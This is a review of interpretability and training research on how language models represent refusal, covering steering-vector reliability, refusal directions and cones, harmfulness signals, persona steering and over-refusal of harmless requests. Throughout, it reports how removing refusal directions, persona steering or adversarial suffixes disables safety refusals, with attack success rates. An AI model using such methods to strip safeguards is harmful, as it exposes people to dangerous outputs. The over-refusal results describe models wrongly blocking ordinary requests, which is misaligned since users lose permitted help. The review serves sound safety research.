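Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether existing methods for finding safety-critical weights or neurons identify the same components on different data. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests, then divided the number of components identified in all ten runs by the number identified in at least one. Most of these overlap scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one method scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. The scores fell after they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, for example from 0.29 to 0.18 in one setting on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A fourth method, which looks for whole safety layers, did not work when they tried to reproduce it.

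Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. That seems right, but an overlap of 0.18 is well above chance. Each list in that setting started from the top 1% of the weights, and ten random lists of that size would have almost no weights in common. There may be a small set of weights common to all the lists, and a much larger set that depends on which harmful requests are used.

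The success of LSSF, which needed only a few directions of a safety vector, supports the other side. This is compatible with the failed projections because Zhou and colleagues choose their directions from the model's outputs during refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues choose theirs from the weight difference alone. Zhou and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiment because it assumes that the part of the vector that suppresses general ability has no effect on safety, which is the point in dispute.

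*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) suggests why a search for a safety subspace might fail even if one exists. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the paper's mathematical model, searching among these features can recover the subspace almost exactly, while searching among the original activations always leaves some error. But here too the proof assumes that a set of safety-relevant features exists, so it cannot show that real models have one.

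### How reliably a vector moves behavior

Early work on steering mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions, personality and attitude to risk. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer showing the behavior. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The vector works as intended on a question if the slope is positive and has the opposite effect if it is negative.

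In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, partly because of the format of the questions. The vector worked better on some datasets when the intended answer was option A and on others when it was option B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they computed the vectors. Vectors usually still worked after a change of prompt, though less well. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is awkward because steering is meant to produce behavior that the model does not normally show.

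Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, with rates ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Vectors tended to work better when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way across pairs, and when the two groups were well separated along the vector. A developer can check both properties before steering.

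Braun and colleagues also computed vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds worked about equally well on average, but the cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects, none of them is the only direction for that behavior. This is evidence against the behavior being isolated in a single direction, and later experiments on refusal support the same conclusion.

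Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes the failures to behaviors that the model represents nonlinearly, so that no constant shift fits them. That may be true of some failures, but the bias toward option A or B suggests that in others the vector partly represents something other than the target behavior. The effect of steering also depends on the state of the model. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on trivia questions that the models had answered wrongly. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the wrong answer had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model had kept giving the same one.

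These reliability studies did not test refusal of harmful requests, and nearly all their questions were multiple choice. Conditional steering had strong results in earlier experiments, which suggests that refusal is one of the easier behaviors to steer.

### Sharp and flat directions

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation that applies to refusal. It defines a loss L(v), which is low when the steering vector v makes a chosen first word likely, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". The *steering Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v, describes how sharply the loss curves as v moves in each direction.

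Take a vector with two entries and a loss of 50v₁² + 0.5v₂². The Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting from zero, a nudge of 0.1 to the first entry raises the loss by 0.5, while the same nudge to the second raises it by 0.005. The first direction is *sharp* and the second is *flat*. In the real models the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature they estimated ranged from 50 to 3,727. (Curvature alone doesn't prove that the model responds nonlinearly, because the loss is the logarithm of a probability and would curve anyway.)

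The experiment covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviors and three layers, for a total of 36 conditions. In each, Azizi and colleagues computed an ordinary difference-in-means vector, kept only its component in the 15 sharpest directions, and steered with that component. The steering favored the opposite of the intended behavior on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. For refusal, the rates were 97% to 99% on Qwen2.5-7B, 100% on Llama-3.1-8B and 61% to 72% on Mistral-7B.

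This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors also had reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions exceed 86%. The measure may partly explain the high rates. Azizi and colleagues define it as a comparison between the probabilities of an intended and an opposite word after steering, without subtracting the difference before steering. They also stretched the sharp part to the length of the whole vector. The sharp part normally makes up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so stretching made it roughly 4 to 10 times as strong as it is in ordinary steering.

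The more convincing test leaves the vector at its normal length and subtracts the sharp part, which barely changes the vector's direction. On Llama, the sharp part was 2.6% of the squared length, and removing it cut the disturbance to the model's next-word predictions to between a quarter and a third. The effect on refusal was large:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | Ordinary vector | Sharp part removed |
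|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

A vector meant to strengthen refusal weakened it, but removing a small component of the vector reversed the effect. Flipping the vector's sign was less effective, reaching 68% in a Qwen layer where removing the component reached 98%. The corrected vector did better than the ordinary one in all 25 conditions across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal.

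This is a real example of what the three-entry illustration described, where a small component has a large effect. It also shows again that reading a behavior from activations is different from changing it. A vector can point from one group of activations to the other and still push the model the wrong way, because the later layers amplify a few of its components far more than the rest.

### Which claims hold where

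| Claim | In the activations | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Holds for safety in the models tested | Fails for the share of an update inside the alignment subspace |
| Moving | Holds on average for many behaviors, but not for every input | Holds for most repaired models, with exceptions such as the medical one |
| Proportion | Holds at best over a limited range of strengths | Not established, and interference grows away from the original weights |
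| Isolation | Not established, and unlikely for a single direction | Unsupported for the main directions of alignment, open for smaller ones |

Isolation, the claim that a direction affects only safety behavior, is the weakest claim in both weight space and activation space, but fixed weight edits depend on it more than conditional steering does. Conditional steering can use a direction that affects many things besides refusal, because it checks the activation first and leaves most harmless requests unchanged. A fixed weight edit has no such check, so anything else in the safety vector affects every input that uses the same features. The edit must either contain only safety-related changes or be small enough that the other changes do little harm.

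## What activation experiments show about how refusal is represented

Much of the work on steering refusal starts from the claim that a model represents refusal along a single direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the difference vector that did best on two causal tests.

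The removal test erases the direction from the model's activations. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on that direction. The addition test adds the direction to the activations while the model reads a harmless request, to see whether this alone causes a refusal. In all 13 models, removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

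Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Sufficient" fits the results well, but "necessary" is too strong for some models. The table shows attack success rates on 159 harmful requests. (Removing a direction throughout the stream has an exact equivalent in the weights, which the researchers used here, so the results apply to weight edits too.)

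| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the refusal direction removed, Llama 2 70B still resisted over 95% of the requests when given its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The model probably has another way to produce a refusal. Further tests suggested that the prompt's content does not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

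Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say it is unclear what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Their method also keeps only one vector per model, so it cannot show that there is only one.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to train a vector that passes both causal tests and, when removed, leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then trained several perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ together, so that every mixture of the form

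r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λᵢ below zero

would pass too. These mixtures form a *cone*. If b₁ is (1, 0, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (3, 4, 0) but not (3, −4, 0), because a negative amount of b₂ would push away from refusal.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The researchers checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing them one at a time. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions.

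The vectors in a cone do not necessarily act separately, even if they are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular refusal direction became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. They therefore define a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged in every layer.

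Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that came close to satisfying this condition and still affected refusal. Each new direction had less effect than the ones before it, though still more than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce this improvement. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

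However, a single mechanism with several inputs would produce much the same results. Suppose activations have two entries, and the model refuses whenever their sum is above 3. A harmful request gives (2, 2) and a harmless one gives (0, 0).

| Direction | Sum for the harmful request after removal | Sum for the harmless request after adding 4 times the direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 4 |
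| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 5.6 |

All three directions pass both tests, as does every other direction between the first two. Removing (1, 0) has no effect on the second entry, and removing both entries lowers the sum more than removing one, even though there is only one decision, based on one sum. The cones are good evidence that refusal has several inputs, but weaker evidence that several mechanisms determine whether the model refuses.

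The search may also favor similar mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference in means to generate the refusals and harmful answers that the new vectors were trained to reproduce. They acknowledge that training every vector on the same targets may have limited how much the vectors could differ.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusal likely depends in part on a judgment that the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent this judgment separately from the refusal itself.

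Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few fixed tokens come between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Their two reference groups were harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group the model's mistakes resembled, where a mistake was a harmful request it answered or a harmless one it refused.

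| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Resembles harmful requests | Resembles answered requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Resembles harmless requests | Resembles refused requests |

The activations at the end of the instruction therefore reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong, which suggests that the harmfulness signal could be used for monitoring. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, a detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

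Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

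The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, but the unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words typical of refusals. If it makes "No" more likely whatever the question, the test cannot show whether the model's judgment also changed.

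A harmfulness direction measured at the end of an instruction may also partly detect how instructions end. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of the last token explained how far activations lay along such a direction. But this would not easily explain why steering changes the answer to a question about harm. *HARC* (2026) again treats the harmfulness and refusal directions as separable, and trains models to link them more closely.

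### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of prompts on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat:

- six of harmful or inappropriate requests, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice
- two of requests that a text model cannot fulfill, either because they need abilities it lacks ("unsupported") or because they treat it as a person ("humanizing")
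- two of requests that are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer ("incomplete" and "indeterminate")
- one from XSTest, the test of over-refusal.

Each category's direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it should decline and on 32 harmless ones. The table shows cosine similarities between five of these directions in Gemma.

| | Hate speech | Crimes | Unsupported | Incomplete | XSTest |
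|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Crimes | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Unsupported | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Incomplete | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| XSTest | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 1.00 |

Joad and colleagues describe similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical between the directions for different categories in the whole set. Different samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the lower values. The directions for the six categories of harmful or inappropriate requests are more alike, with an average similarity of 0.77. Much of the variation is between safety refusals and other kinds of noncompliance, so a single direction approximates safety refusals better than refusal in general.

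Steering along these directions nevertheless had very similar effects. The researchers tested each direction on 100 prompts that Gemma should refuse and 100 harmless ones. Each cell below gives Gemma's refusal rate on the prompts it should refuse, then on the harmless ones.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
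| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Humanizing | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Incomplete | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

The paper's main comparison uses the highest strength, where nearly all refusal rates are close to 100%. This reveals little, because any strong enough push toward refusal would have the same effect. The weaker settings are more informative. At strength 30, wrongful refusals ranged from 38% to 82%, so the directions differ in how strongly they push toward refusal. But the trade-off between correct and wrongful refusals is much the same, since the humanizing direction at strength 60 gives nearly the same two rates as the crimes direction at strength 30.

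There was one clear exception. On Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%, which was their level without steering.

The wording of the refusals changed more. When steered along the humanizing direction, Gemma answered a question about stealing from an old lady by saying that it is an AI assistant and cannot steal. The incomplete direction made it say that it did not understand. A language model sorted 25 refusals per direction by stated reason. On Gemma, the humanizing and unsupported directions always produced appeals to limited ability, and the inappropriate-topics direction always produced appeals to safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent on Llama, where the humanizing direction most often produced safety refusals.

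Removal showed larger differences than addition. After Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety refusals, the models still declined this share of prompts:

| Prompts | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Humanizing | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

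The researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused before the removal, so only Gemma's figures show a fall from 100%. Its refusals of hate speech and crimes disappeared, but over a third of its refusals in the other four categories remained, so those must depend partly on something other than what was removed.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the directions for the 11 categories one at a time. On Gemma, removing a single direction never reversed more than 14% of the refusals in a pool drawn from all the categories, although adding any one of them at full strength made the model refuse almost everything. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

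Refusals across the 11 categories probably do share a component, but a smaller one than the main text of Joad and colleagues' paper implies. The main text reports that removing one direction computed from an even mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, which would suggest a large shared component. But the appendix attributes those figures to other ways of choosing prompts, and its averages for the even mixture are only 35% to 46%.

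### Features inside the directions

Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to find out what the 11 directions have in common. These networks rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned features. There are usually many more features than entries in the activation, but training encourages the network to set nearly all of the features' coefficients to zero. For example, if the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the network would ideally write the activation (2, 2) as twice the third feature alone. Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

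For Gemma, each autoencoder had 16,384 features. Joad and colleagues ranked these by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features raised both correct and wrongful refusals, as the ordinary directions had. Random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects. The researchers could also rebuild each ordinary direction from its refusal features, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

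They conclude that all kinds of refusal use a common core of features, plus others specific to one or a few kinds. Features they labeled "harmful content requests" and "disinformation & defamation" appeared in every setting. Others appeared only for particular categories, such as one for exact predictions of the future and one for drawing pictures. Some labels depended on which examples GPT-4 saw. It labeled one feature as public-harm communications when it saw prompts from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when it saw only prompts about the model's abilities.

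The size of the common core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 features for each category and reported that about 880 appear in all 11 lists. That cannot be right, because their own tables show pairs of lists with as few as 731 features in common. Even 731 is far more than the about 61 expected by chance. However, only a few features are active on any one prompt, so much of each list may be features that barely differ between refused and answered prompts. The steering results with ten features are better evidence for a shared core.

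### Wrongful refusals

If all refusals share one mechanism, suppressing it should remove wrongful refusals too. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, using harmless tasks with alarming content, such as rating the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Removing the direction for harmful requests reduced wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, but reduced correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%.

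Maskey and colleagues explain this by how the model organizes prompts. In the middle layers, activations cluster mainly by task, such as translation or answering sentiment questions. A wrongly refused translation stays in the translation cluster, slightly displaced from the translations that the model completes. The direction of displacement differs from task to task, so no single vector fits all the wrongful refusals well. A method that took the task into account eliminated the wrongful refusals, but it still reduced correct refusals from 65% to 30%.

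The difference was much smaller in two other models. The table shows how well the best single direction summarizes each type of refusal across tasks.

| Model | Wrongful refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

In Gemma 3, the directions for wrongful and correct refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so they were nearly the same. Joad and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.10 in a similar comparison in Gemma 2. These results differ too much to conclude yet that models in general represent wrongful refusals separately.

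### Personas and written reasoning

Other parts of a model's state can override the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona, an assistant that does whatever the user asks. This direction was close to perpendicular to the refusal direction in both models they tested (cosine similarities of −0.18 and −0.28). Adding it in layer 20 cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama became less compliant than the 1.6% figure suggests, because Zhong and Li classed 56% of its outputs as degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text.

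Zhong and Li then tried to restore Llama's refusals. Adding the refusal direction in an early layer had almost no effect, while adding it in layer 22 raised the refusal rate to 42.8%. They infer that the model still computes a refusal signal and that the persona blocks its expression in later layers.

Removing the persona direction in layer 20 had the strongest effect, returning refusals to 96.8%. But the direction had just been added in that layer, so removing it simply undid the steering. Removing it in layer 22 is a better test because two layers had already processed the change. This brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The persona's effect therefore passes mostly through the layers after layer 22. The experiment does not show that ordinary changes of persona, without such strong steering, control refusal in the same way.

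Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and that text can also carry a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal and varied how they handled its chain of thought.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
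|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering along the single direction reversed only 39% of refusals. Reasoning that favors refusal evidently leads the model back to refusing even when steering weakens the signal in its activations. In the last row, reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect, making the model comply almost half the time after the steering had stopped. Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the written reasoning jointly represent refusal. They tested only one model and did not check which parts of the reasoning affected the outcome.

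When the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering, one direction reversed 94% of refusals, so these results limit the single-direction account less than they may seem to. The direction explains less once the model has written its reasoning, because the model can draw on that text when generating later tokens.

### How one control can have many parts

The evidence for one refusal direction is compatible with the evidence for many because they concern different properties. Maskey and colleagues distinguish *causal linearity*, where changing one direction changes behavior, from *representational linearity*, where one direction summarizes the activations well. For refusals of harmful requests, causal linearity holds in most of the models tested, but representational linearity holds only approximately.

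Suppose the later layers respond roughly to a weighted sum w·h, and the model refuses when this sum is high. Adding a vector v changes the sum by w·v, so any v with positive w·v pushes toward refusal. Half of all possible directions do so at least slightly, which would explain why the directions found by Joad and colleagues had similar effects when added. Many different features can contribute to the sum in ordinary use, and removing one direction takes away only that direction's contribution. This would explain why removing just one often did little.

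### Why success does not prove ordinary use

An intervention can even work through a direction that the model never uses. Suppose that activations have three entries, and that harmful requests give (1, 0, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0, 0). Later layers ignore the first entry, and the model refuses if the second and third add up to more than 0.6. The second entry is always zero in ordinary use, so the third makes the decision. Now test the direction (1, 1, 0):

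| Request | Activation | Second plus third entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unmodified | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | Refuses |
| Harmful, direction removed | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0.5 | Answers |
| Harmless, unmodified | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless, direction added | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Refuses |

The direction passes both causal tests, and its first entry lets it separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But the model doesn't use that entry, and the second entry changes only when someone intervenes.

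The difference in means partly avoids this problem. In the example it is (1, 0, 1), which includes the unused first entry but not the dormant second one, because an entry that never varies cannot differ between the two averages. Gradient descent can include the dormant entry because it is used to find any direction that changes the output. The directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues therefore need more evidence that the model ordinarily uses them than the one found by Arditi and colleagues.

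Evidence that a model uses the refusal direction has to come from an unmodified model. Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen 1.8B with an *adversarial suffix*, a string of text that stops the model from refusing when it follows a harmful request. The suffix lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. These changes are what we would expect if the model uses the direction to refuse, but the experiment covered only one suffix and one small model.

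Wollschläger and colleagues tried something similar with one of their independent directions. They trained suffixes to weaken it, and these suppressed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction had. Text alone can therefore affect the direction, but ordinary prompts may not, since the researchers optimized these suffixes to do so.

A developer who only wants more refusals may not need to know whether the model normally uses the direction, as long as steering along it produces them and has few other effects. This matters more for monitoring, because an operator who watches a direction that the model doesn't use could miss a jailbreak that works through another mechanism.

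## What training experiments show about how refusal is built into the weights

Experiments on a finished model, such as those by Arditi and colleagues, can find a direction that controls refusal, but they cannot show where it came from or whether different training would have put the control somewhere else. To study these questions, researchers compare models from different stages of training, or train one base model in several ways, and examine the models' internals.

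### Inherited or installed

Safety training might create a model's refusal direction, or only strengthen one that pretraining already built. In the second case, a direction computed from the base model should also control refusal in the fine-tuned model.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and Tulu 3 SFT, which other developers made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction, then removed it on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones.

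| Model | Source of the direction | Refusals of harmful requests, before → after removal | Refusals of harmless requests, before → after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| Tulu | Tulu | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| Tulu | Base | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Instruct | Tulu | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

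The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model, but the direction separating true from false statements worked about equally well whichever model it came from. Du and colleagues conclude that later training preserves the truthfulness direction but changes the refusal direction.

The failed transfer is hard to interpret because the base direction also worked badly in the base model. That model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may mostly reflect what harmful requests are about. In a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the base direction transferred fairly well. Removing it cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, while removing the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base direction only cut refusals from 98% to 87%.

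In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that chat training in Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B reinforces a refusal mechanism the base models already have. The base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and both refused 3% of harmless ones. A direction from the chat model's activations could also cause or prevent refusals in the base model.

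The two results for Gemma are compatible because a direction can transfer from the chat model to the base model without transferring the other way. Suppose that activations have two entries and that both models refuse when the second entry is above 2. Harmless requests give (0, 0) in both models, while harmful requests give (3, 1) in the base model and (0, 4) in the chat model. The difference-in-means directions are therefore (3, 1) for the base model and (0, 4) for the chat model.

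| Test | Resulting activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the chat direction to a harmless request in the base model | (0, 4) | Refuses |
| Add the base direction to a harmless request in the chat model | (3, 1) | Answers |
| Remove the chat direction from a harmful request in the chat model | (0, 0) | Answers |
| Remove the base direction from a harmful request in the chat model | (−1.2, 3.6) | Refuses |

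Here the rule for refusing comes from pretraining, and safety training only moves harmful requests to where the rule applies. If Gemma works roughly like this, its refusal comes partly from pretraining and partly from safety training.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3-7B through training, using the checkpoints its developer publishes. The base model had only a weak precursor of the finished model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.155, about twice what random directions with matching variances would reach. More pretraining did not bring them closer. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base direction settled into its final form, but its similarity to the finished model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

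For contrast, Reblitz-Richardson tracked a subspace for moral content, which reached a similarity of 0.999 with its final pretraining form. The subspace's similarity after supervised fine-tuning, 0.757, is the fairer comparison with the refusal direction's 0.155. Pretraining evidently gives this model much of its representation of moral content but little of its refusal direction.

### Why repeated openings concentrate refusal

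Refusals in training data tend to start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that these shared openings help explain why so much of refusal lies along one direction.

Consider the loss on the first word of a refusal. Its gradient with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − wᵣ

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to token k, wₖ is that token's output vector, and r is the correct first token. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so roughly toward wᵣ. If every refusal starts with the same token, every harmful prompt contributes a push toward the same vector.

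Labunets measures concentration by *stable rank*, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if everything lies along one direction and higher if the strength is spread over several. For the matrix of correct first tokens, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so four equally common first tokens give a stable rank of 4. If 80% of refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25, however varied the other first tokens are.

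In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, this difference persisted in the activations that matter for refusal, although the rest of the network could have erased it. More varied openings went with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then suppressed refusal less. These results come from one small model and partly synthetic training data, and a model that still refuses after losing one direction might depend on only two or three. But varying the first words of refusals would take very little effort.

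### Three training methods on three models

Nguyen and colleagues varied the training objective itself. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways:

- plain fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts
- fine-tuning with reasoning, in which the answers first explain why the request is safe or harmful
- odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO).

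The evaluation used WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial harmful prompts; StrongREJECT, which mixes direct requests with six kinds of attack; and the safe prompts in XSTest. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Model | Measure | Base | Plain | Reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | WildJailbreak attack success | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama | StrongREJECT attack success | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
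| Llama | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | WildJailbreak attack success | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma | StrongREJECT attack success | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | WildJailbreak attack success | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen | StrongREJECT attack success | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

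ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, and it over-refused less than plain fine-tuning on every model. Only the first two methods had matched training data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they trained it on 11,179 safety prompts and no ordinary ones. Some of its advantage may come from training on nearly three times as many safety prompts as the other methods.

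In all three models, each training method also produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The size of the direction relative to the activations peaked in the later middle layers of Llama and Qwen after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

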